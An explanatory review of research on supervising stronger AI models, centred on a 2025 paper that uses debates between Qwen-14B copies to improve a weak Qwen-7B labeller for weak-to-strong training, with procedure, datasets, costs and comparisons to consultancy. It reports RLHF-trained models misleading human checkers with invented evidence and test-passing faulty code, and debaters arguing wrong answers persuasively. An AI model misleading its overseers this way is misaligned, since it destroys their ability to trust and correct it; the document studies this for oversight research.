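# Using debate between strong AI models to improve the weak supervisor that trains them

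## The supervision problem and the two remedies combined here

Debate and weak-to-strong generalization are two proposals for training an AI model that is more capable than its supervisor. In a debate, two copies of the strong model argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers and ends up more accurate than that supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) combines the two. The strong model's arguments help a weak model learn a task, and the weak model then labels the strong model's training data. The experiments use pairs of language models, with the weaker one standing in for a human, because the problem of humans supervising models more capable than themselves lies partly in the future.

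### Why human feedback gives out

Developers steer AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read several responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those picks, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This process relies on people's opinions of the answers and doesn't require anyone to know the right one. That works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

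*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. They could still approve it, but training would then rely on labels that are partly guesswork.

A supervisor who is misled may be a worse problem than one who guesses. RLHF trains a model to produce whatever earns approval, even when that isn't the correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive anyone. The researchers applied RLHF to two models of about seven billion parameters, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems, and paid people to check the output before and after.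 The checkers had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Their approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong output that checkers accepted as right rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. After training, the question-answering model backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that still passed the checkers' own tests.

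These models were not more capable than the people checking them. The correct answers came from other people who had no time limit, so strictly the experiment tested supervisors who were short of time. But a supervisor who is less capable than the model cannot fix mistakes by taking longer, and there is no obvious reason to expect supervision to work better in that case.

OpenAI called the general problem "superalignment". *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at that point. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, align it, and have it work on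 the rest of the problem. For tasks that people find hard to evaluate, the team wanted to get a training signal by using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and by better understanding how models generalize from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they cannot. Lang and colleagues combine versions of these two approaches.

The team did not last its four years. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. It later collapsed, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival company, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The problem is still open. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, who is now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had yet solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree, a remark reported by Singh,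 in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

### Weak supervisor, strong student, strong ceiling

This problem is hard to study because if nobody can evaluate a superhuman model's answers, nobody can measure whether its training worked. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogous setup, using a small model in place of the human, a large model in place of the superhuman system, and tasks with known answers. Their experiment has three phases.

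1. They make the weak supervisor by finetuning a small pretrained model (that is, training it further on one task) on ground-truth labels, the correct answers that come with the dataset. The small model then predicts answers for examples it has not seen. These predictions are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
2. They finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
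3. They finetune the same large model on ground-truth labels instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the strong model could do on the task.

In the real problem the third phase would be impossible. Here it supplies the yardstick, which the 2024 conference version of the paper writes out as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

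Take an invented case in which the weak supervisor gets 65% of the test questions right, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 80%. The gap is 25 points, the student has closed 15 of them, and the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels served as well as the correct ones would have. (The ratio turns erratic when the supervisor and the ceiling are close together.)

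It is not obvious that the PGR should ever be above zero, because the student is trained on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, and with unlimited data a student that fitted those labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake. Burns and colleagues hope for better because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge. A model that can write complicated code, for example, presumably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing representations are relevant to the task, and fairly poor labels might be enough for that.

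Experiments reported by Burns and colleagues in December 2023 partly supported the hope. They used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model of roughly GPT-2's level. The figure rose to nearly 80% when they added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, the plain method usually recovered only about 10%. RLHF depends on this third task, so the results are hard to read as good news for RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that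 naive human supervision would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Those figures are out of date, but researchers still use the set-up. In April 2026 Anthropic researchers ran it with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents for 800 hours in total, reached 0.97, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but one of the top methods brought no significant gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production systems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive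 a PGR score each time. People supervising a superhuman model would not have such a score to guide them.

Burns and colleagues (2023) also tested whether the kind of error in the weak labels matters as well as the number. In a simplified version of the experiment, they flipped labels at random to match a real weak model's accuracy, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they built supervisors whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on them. In the most extreme test, they wrote the weak label into the question itself, and the average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. So a method could make the weak supervisor more accurate and still help the student little, if the remaining errors are easy for the student to copy. In debate, a judge that is consistently persuaded by one style of argument would make such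 errors.

### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a supervisor judge work it could not judge unaided. In one such method, a second model criticises the first one's output. Another breaks a hard problem into parts small enough for a person to check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Anthropic uses the term more broadly for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people, including weak-to-strong training, but the narrower sense is more useful here.

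*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a method of scalable oversight, as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, meaning each agent gains what the other loses, and the agents train by playing it repeatedly. After training, they can answer questions without debating.

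Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare every destination in the world. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice cannot assess a champion's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two champions, and the result is evidence about the opening.

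Debate rests on a premise that Irving and colleagues state as a claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If Bob's answer has a hidden flaw, Alice should be able to find it and explain it in terms the judge can follow, and Bob, expecting this, should do better by telling the truth. If lying is easier than refuting a lie, the same game trains better liars. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, though they also offer a complexity-theory argument for idealised players. Their first test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This test somewhat overstates how well debate works in language, where agents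 can make false statements, because the agents could only reveal real pixels.

### Putting the two together

Soon after the OpenAI paper appeared, Ansh Radhakrishnan wrote on the forum LessWrong that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization are two approaches to the same problem, and that researchers should mix them freely. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor to produce better labels. Weak-to-strong methods leave the supervisor as it is and try to get more out of poor labels. The invented numbers from earlier show why the gains might add up. Suppose a debate lifts the weak supervisor from 65% to 72%, and the student still recovers 0.6 of the gap to the ceiling of 90%. The student then reaches 82.8% instead of 80%. This gain depends heavily on the recovered fraction staying at 0.6, which may not hold given what Burns and colleagues found about the structure of errors.

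Leike had much the same thought in December 2023. Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, expected that developers would use both, not least because he was wary of the "leap of faith" involved in trusting generalization where nobody can check it. He listed eight combinations:

- People compare responses with an AI's assistance, and the strongest model learns from their preferences, by weak-to-strong methods, to act as the reward model.
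- People judge debates, and the strongest model learns to extend their verdicts to new debates. Leike calls this "Debate + W2SG".
- Developers split a task into smaller and smaller pieces, then supervise the smallest ones with a reward model that weak-to-strong training has produced.
- Weak-to-strong training comes first, and the resulting model takes part in a scalable oversight procedure.
- Scalable oversight comes first, and weak-to-strong training follows.
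- Developers use scalable oversight wherever people can supervise the task with help, and fall back on generalization elsewhere, for instance where checking an answer is no easier than producing it.
- Scalable oversight does the training, and a reward model from weak-to-strong training evaluates the result.
- A reward model from weak-to-strong training does the training, and people then search for faults in the result with the model's own assistance.

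The procedure of Lang and colleagues resembles the second item but uses debate at a different stage. In Leike's version, the strong model sees human verdicts on debates and has to predict what people would decide about debates they never read. In Lang and colleagues' version, the weak model trains on ground-truth labels with the strong model's arguments from the debate as extra context. It then labels new examples, and the strong model learns the task from those labels. The debate is meant to produce a better labeller, and the weak-to-strong step follows much as Burns and colleagues designed it.

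This arrangement requires more of the weak model than the 2023 experiments did. Radhakrishnan pointed out that scalable oversight needs a supervisor able to follow basic instructions, whereas weak-to-strong research is most interesting when the supervisor is far behind the student. A GPT-2-level model suits weak-to-strong research, but in his judgement it falls well short of what oversight techniques need to work at all. A study that combines the two therefore needs a weak model that can make some use of an argument but is still clearly weaker than the debaters.

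## The procedure from start to finish

Lang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, use two models from the company's openly available Qwen family. Qwen-7B is the weak supervisor, and Qwen-14B, with about twice as many parameters, is the strong model. Like Radhakrishnan, they judged GPT-2 models too weak to be the supervisor. Using Qwen-7B leaves a narrow capability gap between the two models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) pairs the same Qwen-14B with the smaller GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B under nearly the same training settings.

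For one dataset, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Turn the dataset into yes/no items. Most items show a question with one proposed answer, and the label says whether that answer is correct. Sample at most 20,000 items and split them at random into two halves.
2. Have two copies of Qwen-14B debate every item, in both halves, for three turns. Debater A argues that the proposed answer is correct. Debater B argues that it is incorrect and lists flaws in A's argument. A then replies to B. Save the transcript.
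3. Repeat the debates with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) until every item has four different transcripts.
4. Append one transcript to each item in the first half and finetune Qwen-7B on the result, using ground-truth labels. Train for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data, in batches of 32 items. Do this four times, with a different set of transcripts each time, to get four weak models.
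5. Give each weak model the second half, again with its own set of transcripts appended. Record the probability that it assigns to "correct" for each item.
6. Average the four probabilities. The average is the item's soft label.
7. Finetune a fresh copy of Qwen-14B on the second half with these soft labels, again for two epochs in batches of 32. This copy is the strong student.

On all four datasets that Lang and colleagues tried, this student was more accurate than one trained on labels from a weak model that saw no debates.

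The data handling and default settings come from code that Burns and colleagues released for their weak-to-strong experiments. They warn that the code is not well tested, and say it reproduces the pattern of their results with a large gap in model size and several seeds. A twofold gap is not large by their standards, so it is worth running the procedure more than once.

### Turning four datasets into yes/no items

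Only BoolQ was made up of yes/no questions originally. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected 16,000 questions that people had typed into Google, such as whether there are blue whales in the Atlantic Ocean, and paired each one with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. An item is the passage plus the question, and the label is the answer.

SciQ contains 13,679 school science questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, paid crowd workers to write them from textbook passages. To make the wrong answers plausible, the researchers trained a model on real exam questions and used it to suggest candidates to the workers.

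*Cosmos QA* (2019) introduced the third dataset, CosmosQA, which tests common sense about everyday stories from blogs. The questions mostly concern the causes and effects of events. Each has four candidate answers, and sometimes the correct one is "none of the above". The training portion has 25,262 questions, according to *Commonsense Evidence Generation and Injection in Reading Comprehension* (2020), so the cap of 20,000 applies here.

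AnthropicHH records which of two responses from an AI assistant people preferred. The code of Burns and colleagues shows the model only one of the two conversations, chosen at random, and the label records whether people preferred it. The label is hard to predict because a good response can lose to a better one that the model never sees. Even Qwen-14B trained on ground-truth labels gets only 50.8% right. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) uses the other three datasets but omits AnthropicHH because earlier results on it were extremely noisy.

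For questions with several candidate answers, Lang and colleagues describe making a new item from each question-answer pair, with as many correct as incorrect pairs per question. This keeps the data balanced, so a model that labels every item correct scores about 50%. The released code instead flips a coin for each question and pairs it with either the correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, so each question yields one item. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), which follows the set-up of Burns and colleagues, reports SciQ halves of 5,839 and 5,838 items, which is consistent with one item per question.

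Anyone rebuilding the experiment who makes two items from each question has to keep both in the same half. Otherwise a weak model could learn the answer to a question during training and then label the same question later, which would make its labels look better than they should.

The balance is also less exact than described. In BoolQ's training questions, 62% of the answers are "yes", and the released code does not rebalance them. The code also marks a CosmosQA item as incorrect whenever the true answer is "none of the above", which leaves that dataset with slightly more incorrect items than correct ones.

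### One question through every step

Lang and colleagues illustrate the debate with a science question about an electromagnet. Debater A defends the correct answer, and debater B defends an incorrect one. The example below keeps the subject and the course of the debate, but its wording is invented.

Suppose the question asks what kind of magnet works only while an electric current flows through it, and the proposed answer is "an electromagnet". The answer is correct, but the item is in the second half, so the weak models will have to determine that themselves.

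Debater A first explains that an electromagnet is a coil of wire, usually wound around an iron core. The current in the coil creates the magnetic field, which disappears when the current stops. Debater B objects that the iron core is the real magnet. B argues that iron stays magnetic once magnetised, so the device keeps working without a current and the proposed answer must be wrong. In the last turn, A replies that a coil acts as a magnet even without a core. The core only strengthens the coil's field, and the soft iron used for such cores loses nearly all its magnetism when the current stops.

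B's objection is misleading but plausible, since some kinds of iron do stay magnetic. A weak model that read only the first two turns might well believe it. In Lang and colleagues' example, A also uses the last turn to expose B's false claims. They take this as consistent with the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but one example chosen to illustrate a method is weak evidence for that premise.

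Unlike the debaters that Irving and colleagues proposed, these are not trained to debate. Lang and colleagues only prompt the pretrained model with the problem, the side it must argue and the transcript so far. B argues for the wrong answer because it is prompted to.

### What the two debaters dispute

The paper describes the debate in two ways that don't quite match. According to the main text, each question comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, and Lang and colleagues randomly assign them to the debaters. In the electromagnet case, B would then have to defend a rival answer, such as "a permanent magnet". The prompts printed in the paper include only one answer, and the debaters dispute whether it is correct, so B can win by casting doubt on it without proposing another.

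The two descriptions agree if the "two answers" are "correct" and "incorrect". This is probably the case, because the items are yes/no questions and the prompts are the most concrete account of what the models received. The numbered steps above follow the prompts. The prompts refer to a "science knowledge question", which suits SciQ but not the other three datasets, so a reader would need to adapt them for those. For BoolQ, the obvious version has A argue for "yes" and B for "no".

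Under the printed prompts, A speaks first and last and always defends the proposed answer. This doesn't reveal the label, because in a balanced dataset the proposed answer is wrong about half the time. It may still bias the debates towards "correct", since A has two turns and B has one. The weak models have some protection against this bias, because they train on thousands of these debates with ground-truth labels and can learn how much weight to give A's last word.

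### From four predictions to one label

A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To get a yes/no answer, Lang and colleagues instead put a classification head on top, which is a small layer with just two outputs. In the code that they build on, the head reads the model's internal state at the last token of the text and produces two numbers, z₀ for "incorrect" and z₁ for "correct". A standard formula turns these into a probability:

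p(correct) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

The head starts with all its weights at zero, so both of its outputs are zero and every item gets a probability of 0.5. Finetuning then adjusts the head and the rest of the model together. With 10,000 items in a half, two epochs in batches of 32 take 625 updates.

Each of the four weak models reads the electromagnet item with its own transcript. These transcripts differ because the debates ran with different seeds. In one of them A might forget to mention the soft iron, and B's objection would go unanswered. Suppose the four models put the probability of "correct" at 0.94, 0.88, 0.41 and 0.89, where the 0.41 comes from the model that read the weaker debate. The soft label is their mean:

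(0.94 + 0.88 + 0.41 + 0.89) / 4 = 0.78

Three of the models strongly favor the right answer, and one, which was given an unlucky transcript, slightly favors the wrong one. The average still favors the right answer, but less strongly than those three models do. If the procedure had used only the fourth model, the label would have favored the wrong answer.

The student then trains on the item with the label 0.78. If the student's own probability for "correct" is q, its loss on this item, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

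L = −[0.78 × ln q + 0.22 × ln(1 − q)]

This loss is smallest, at about 0.53, when q is also 0.78. A student that answers 0.95 has a loss of about 0.70, slightly worse than the loss of about 0.69 for answering 0.5. Training on this item alone would therefore push the student towards its supervisors' level of confidence as well as their verdict. The student also learns from thousands of other items, so it won't necessarily end up at exactly 0.78.

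Lang and colleagues describe adding debate transcripts only to the weak models' inputs, so the student presumably sees just the question and answer. If so, it can answer new questions without a debate.

By default, the code discards every item of 1,024 tokens or more. This rarely matters for a short science question, but three turns of argument can take an item over the limit, particularly in BoolQ and CosmosQA, where the item already includes a passage. Anyone repeating the procedure has to raise the limit or keep the arguments short. Otherwise, they will unintentionally lose the longest debates from the data.

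### Where the correct answers enter

In training, the procedure uses ground-truth labels only for the four weak models, which train on the first half. This step stands in for the competence that a human supervisor would already have. The student trains only on the second half, with only the weak models' labels. The ground-truth labels for the test questions serve only to measure the result.

The correct answers still influence the second half indirectly, because building a balanced set of items requires knowing which candidate answer is right, so that about half the items propose it and the rest propose something else. The weak models therefore label a set in which "correct" and "incorrect" are about equally common, as they were during training. A person supervising a superhuman model would have no such guarantee, since the model's answers might all be right or might all share the same flaw.

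The strong model also appears twice, first as debater and then as student. The debates involve no training, so the student starts from the original pretrained weights. Even so, the model helps shape the labels it is trained on. In Burns and colleagues' original procedure, it has no such influence because the weak supervisor labels the items without help.

### What it costs

Each item needs four debates of three turns, so Qwen-14B has to write 12 arguments per item. For 20,000 items this comes to

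20,000 × 4 × 3 = 240,000 generations.

The weak models need debate transcripts in both halves, to learn from in the first and to produce their labels in the second. The 240,000 figure applies only to datasets large enough to reach the cap. If each question yields one item, the approximate figures for the four datasets are as follows.

| Dataset | Items in both halves | Strong-model generations |
|---|---|---|
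| SciQ | 11,700 | 140,000 |
| BoolQ | 9,400 | 113,000 |
| CosmosQA | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| AnthropicHH | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| Total | 61,100 | 733,000 |

These figures cover only the main version of the method. A version with a single weak model needs one debate per item, or at most 60,000 generations per dataset, and the plain procedure of Burns and colleagues needs no debates. The main version also needs more finetuning runs, because it finetunes four weak models and one student instead of one of each. Later turns take more compute than earlier ones because the debater has to read the whole debate so far before it replies.

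Lang and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation of their approach, but they ran every experiment on a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so it is manageable for models of this size. If people replaced the weak models, four of them would each have to read their own debate on all 10,000 items in the second half, or 40,000 debates in total. At five minutes per debate (an invented figure, and perhaps an optimistic one for hard questions), labelling one dataset would take more than 3,300 hours, not counting any time spent learning to judge debates.

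## Choosing how the strong models argue

Lang and colleagues used the same three-turn debate on every dataset. They also tried different numbers of speakers and turns. Evidence on the other choices (what the judge can see, who picks the sides and whether the debaters are trained) comes mostly from studies in which a judge reads the arguments and picks an answer, and no student is trained.

### One speaker or two

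The standard alternative to debate is consultancy, in which a single strong model (the consultant) argues for one answer with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a worst case of RLHF, where one person has to assess the claims of one expert who may be misleading them. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could ask questions. Lang and colleagues also use a coin flip to decide which answer the consultant defends, but they leave out the questions. Their consultant writes one argument, and the weak model trains with that argument appended to the item in place of a debate.

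Market-making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, also has one speaker, which tries to change the judge's mind. In Lang and colleagues' version, a weak model trained without arguments answers the question first. The strong model then argues for the answer the weak model rejected.

The table gives the strong student's accuracy in per cent, with the PGR in brackets. In the top row, the weak supervisor saw no arguments.

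| Arguments | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 (0.44) | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Consultancy | 91.5 (0.44) | 87.8 (0.46) | 88.3 (0.35) | 49.3 (0.25) |
| Market-making | 91.6 (0.47) | 87.6 (0.41) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Debate | 92.6 (0.76) | 88.7 (0.69) | 88.8 (0.57) | 50.2 (0.70) |

Debate did best on all four datasets, beating the better of the two one-sided methods by 0.5 to 1.0 points. The one-sided methods did about as well as using no arguments, and slightly worse on BoolQ. Lang and colleagues warn that consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, because the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

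Market-making has a similar and possibly bigger handicap. The weak model already gets 90% of SciQ test questions right without arguments, so a speaker that always contradicts it defends the wrong answer about nine times in ten. A weak model trained on such arguments could learn to reject them and return to its earlier answers, which would explain why the market-making row is so close to the top row.

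The comparison is also not quite even. The debate transcripts had three turns, while the others had one. The debate row uses an ensemble of four weak models, and Lang and colleagues don't say explicitly that the other rows do too, although four is their default. If the other rows used one weak model, the fair comparison is with a single weak model that read debates. Its student scored 91.7, 88.2, 88.4 and 49.5, which reduces debate's lead over the better one-sided method to 0.4 points or less.

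Studies with a judge who only reads and decides have found larger differences. Michael and colleagues used hard multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

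When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, this advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. So consultancy can look fairly safe when the consultant is unskilled, which is little reassurance if the aim is to supervise more capable models.

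Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4-Turbo generate 16 candidate arguments each time and kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

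In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the speakers can answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested these two differences separately, again with QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant had seen the other's, gave 75%. A real debate gave 77%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for seven of the nine points gained, and the debaters' replies for at most two.

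Lang and colleagues did not run the version with two independent consultants. It would be a useful test because it needs two generations per item instead of three and would show whether their weak models learn anything from the exchange itself.

### What the judge can see

In the studies above, the judge could not read the text that the debaters were quoting. Earlier experiments that gave the judge some access to the text found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quoted snippets. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to answer each question. Some workers got only the story, some got the story and the snippets, and some got the story, the snippets and the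 arguments. Workers who got the story and the snippets without the arguments were the most accurate.

One possible reason was that the writers never responded to each other, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They kept only the better half of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant, and pushing judges to abstain when unsure did not change the overall conclusion.

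Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, which took about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). In three tasks, only the debaters could read the relevant article, and a tool checked their quotations. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

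Debate beat consultancy on all types of task. Against a judge answering alone, it did well only when the article was hidden, and even there Gemma 7B gained nothing. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than without one (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from.

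On the sixth task, which included images, the difference was not significant either.

The gains are larger with hidden text because the debaters supply facts that the judge lacks. A judge who cannot read the story starts with accuracy close to chance (48% in the model experiments of Khan and colleagues) and so has a lot of room to improve. The quotations provide much of the missing information. Software has checked that the quoted words are in the story, so the judge can rely on them even when they come from the debater with the wrong answer.

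One of the Parrish team's questions was what an alien ship cares about most. In the story, the ship begs its passengers not to hurt themselves because its masters would be displeased. A judge who reads only that line learns most of the answer. The line can't fully rule out the wrong option, in which the masters were bounty hunters, because no quotation can prove that a story never mentions bounty hunters. But a judge who has the story and enough time can find the line and check for bounty hunters without a debate.

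Every judge model that Kenton and colleagues tested did best when given the article itself. Khan and colleagues found the same: a model that could read the story scored 92.5%, while one that read a debate about it scored 76%. Much of the measured gain from debate therefore comes from recovering part of the information the researchers withheld from the judge. Khan and colleagues also expect their results to depend on the checked quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell.

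When the judge can see everything, the debaters can only offer knowledge from their training or better reasoning, and the judge has to be able to tell whether it is sound. Debate can still help people who know little about the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten obscure scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The starting figure is below 50% partly because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, and 57.6% is still a low score for a two-way choice. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%,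 a drop that was not quite significant.

The experiments of Lang and colleagues are among the less favorable cases because the weak model sees everything, including the passages in BoolQ and CosmosQA. Gains of a point or less are about what the work with visible text would suggest. Unlike the judges in these studies, however, their weak models have the advantage of being trained on debates with ground-truth labels. Kenton and colleagues suspected that judges would need some training of this kind before debate could beat direct answering.

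### Assigned or freely chosen sides

Making a model defend a randomly assigned answer is convenient for experiments, but in normal use a model argues for what it takes to be right. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied "open" versions. In open consultancy the consultant picks its own answer, and in open debate one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. They built these versions from existing runs, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. On text tasks with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time.

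A judge in open consultancy could therefore score 84% by agreeing every time, and the judges did tend to agree. They were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. In open debate they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, and they were less accurate on the tasks with hidden articles.

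An advocate of debate might reply that this is not a draw if the purpose is to produce training labels. A judge that approves whatever the strong model believes adds no information, and training on its verdicts would reinforce the strong model's mistakes. An oversight method is useful mainly when the strong model is wrong.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both models choose what to argue. One proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the other, a critic, says whether it agrees and why. With three of five pairs of models, the judge gave better labels than when it heard only the proposer's defence. The other two pairs showed no benefit. Most of the improvement came from judges approving wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. They rejected good solutions about as often in both conditions, perhaps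 because a critic that is free to agree does not have to make up objections to them.

If Qwen-14B could choose its side in Lang and colleagues' procedure, its choice would show which answer it believes, and a weak model could learn to copy that choice without weighing the arguments. The student, a fresh copy of Qwen-14B, would then learn from its own opinions, including the wrong ones. Assigned sides don't reveal what the strong model believes, although some of its beliefs will presumably still show in how well it argues. The disadvantage is that one debater is always arguing for the wrong answer. Lang and colleagues did not test letting the debaters choose.

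### How many turns

Lang and colleagues ran debates of three to six turns on SciQ and AnthropicHH. The student's accuracy fell steadily after three turns, though by less than a percentage point on both datasets. They attributed this to the debater, Qwen-14B, which gets worse at following its instructions as the transcript grows. They chose three turns because that is the shortest debate in which each side criticises the other. They did not test one or two turns, so their results don't show that the second and third turns help.

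Other studies suggest that those turns add little when the debaters are untrained models. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no reply, as after two-turn ones, even with trained debaters. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first message.

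Human debaters seem to benefit more from replying than models do. Michael and colleagues noted that in a quarter of the human debates where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The same judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments on a scale of one to five, and humans scored 2.5 while GPT-4 scored 1.6. Extra turns may therefore help more with models that are better at rebuttal.

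Model judges tend to favor whoever writes more, so Khan and colleagues capped each debater's argument at 150 words and the whole transcript at 900. They also let human judges ask questions between rounds, but this did not change their accuracy.

### Training the debaters to win

Irving and colleagues had planned to train the debaters, but Lang and colleagues left this training out. Later experiments have begun to measure whether it leads to better verdicts or only makes the models better at lying.

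Khan and colleagues approximated training by selecting the most persuasive argument from larger sets of candidates. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The pattern was weaker in the broader set of tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, where stronger debaters helped only a little and choosing the best of four arguments made no significant difference.

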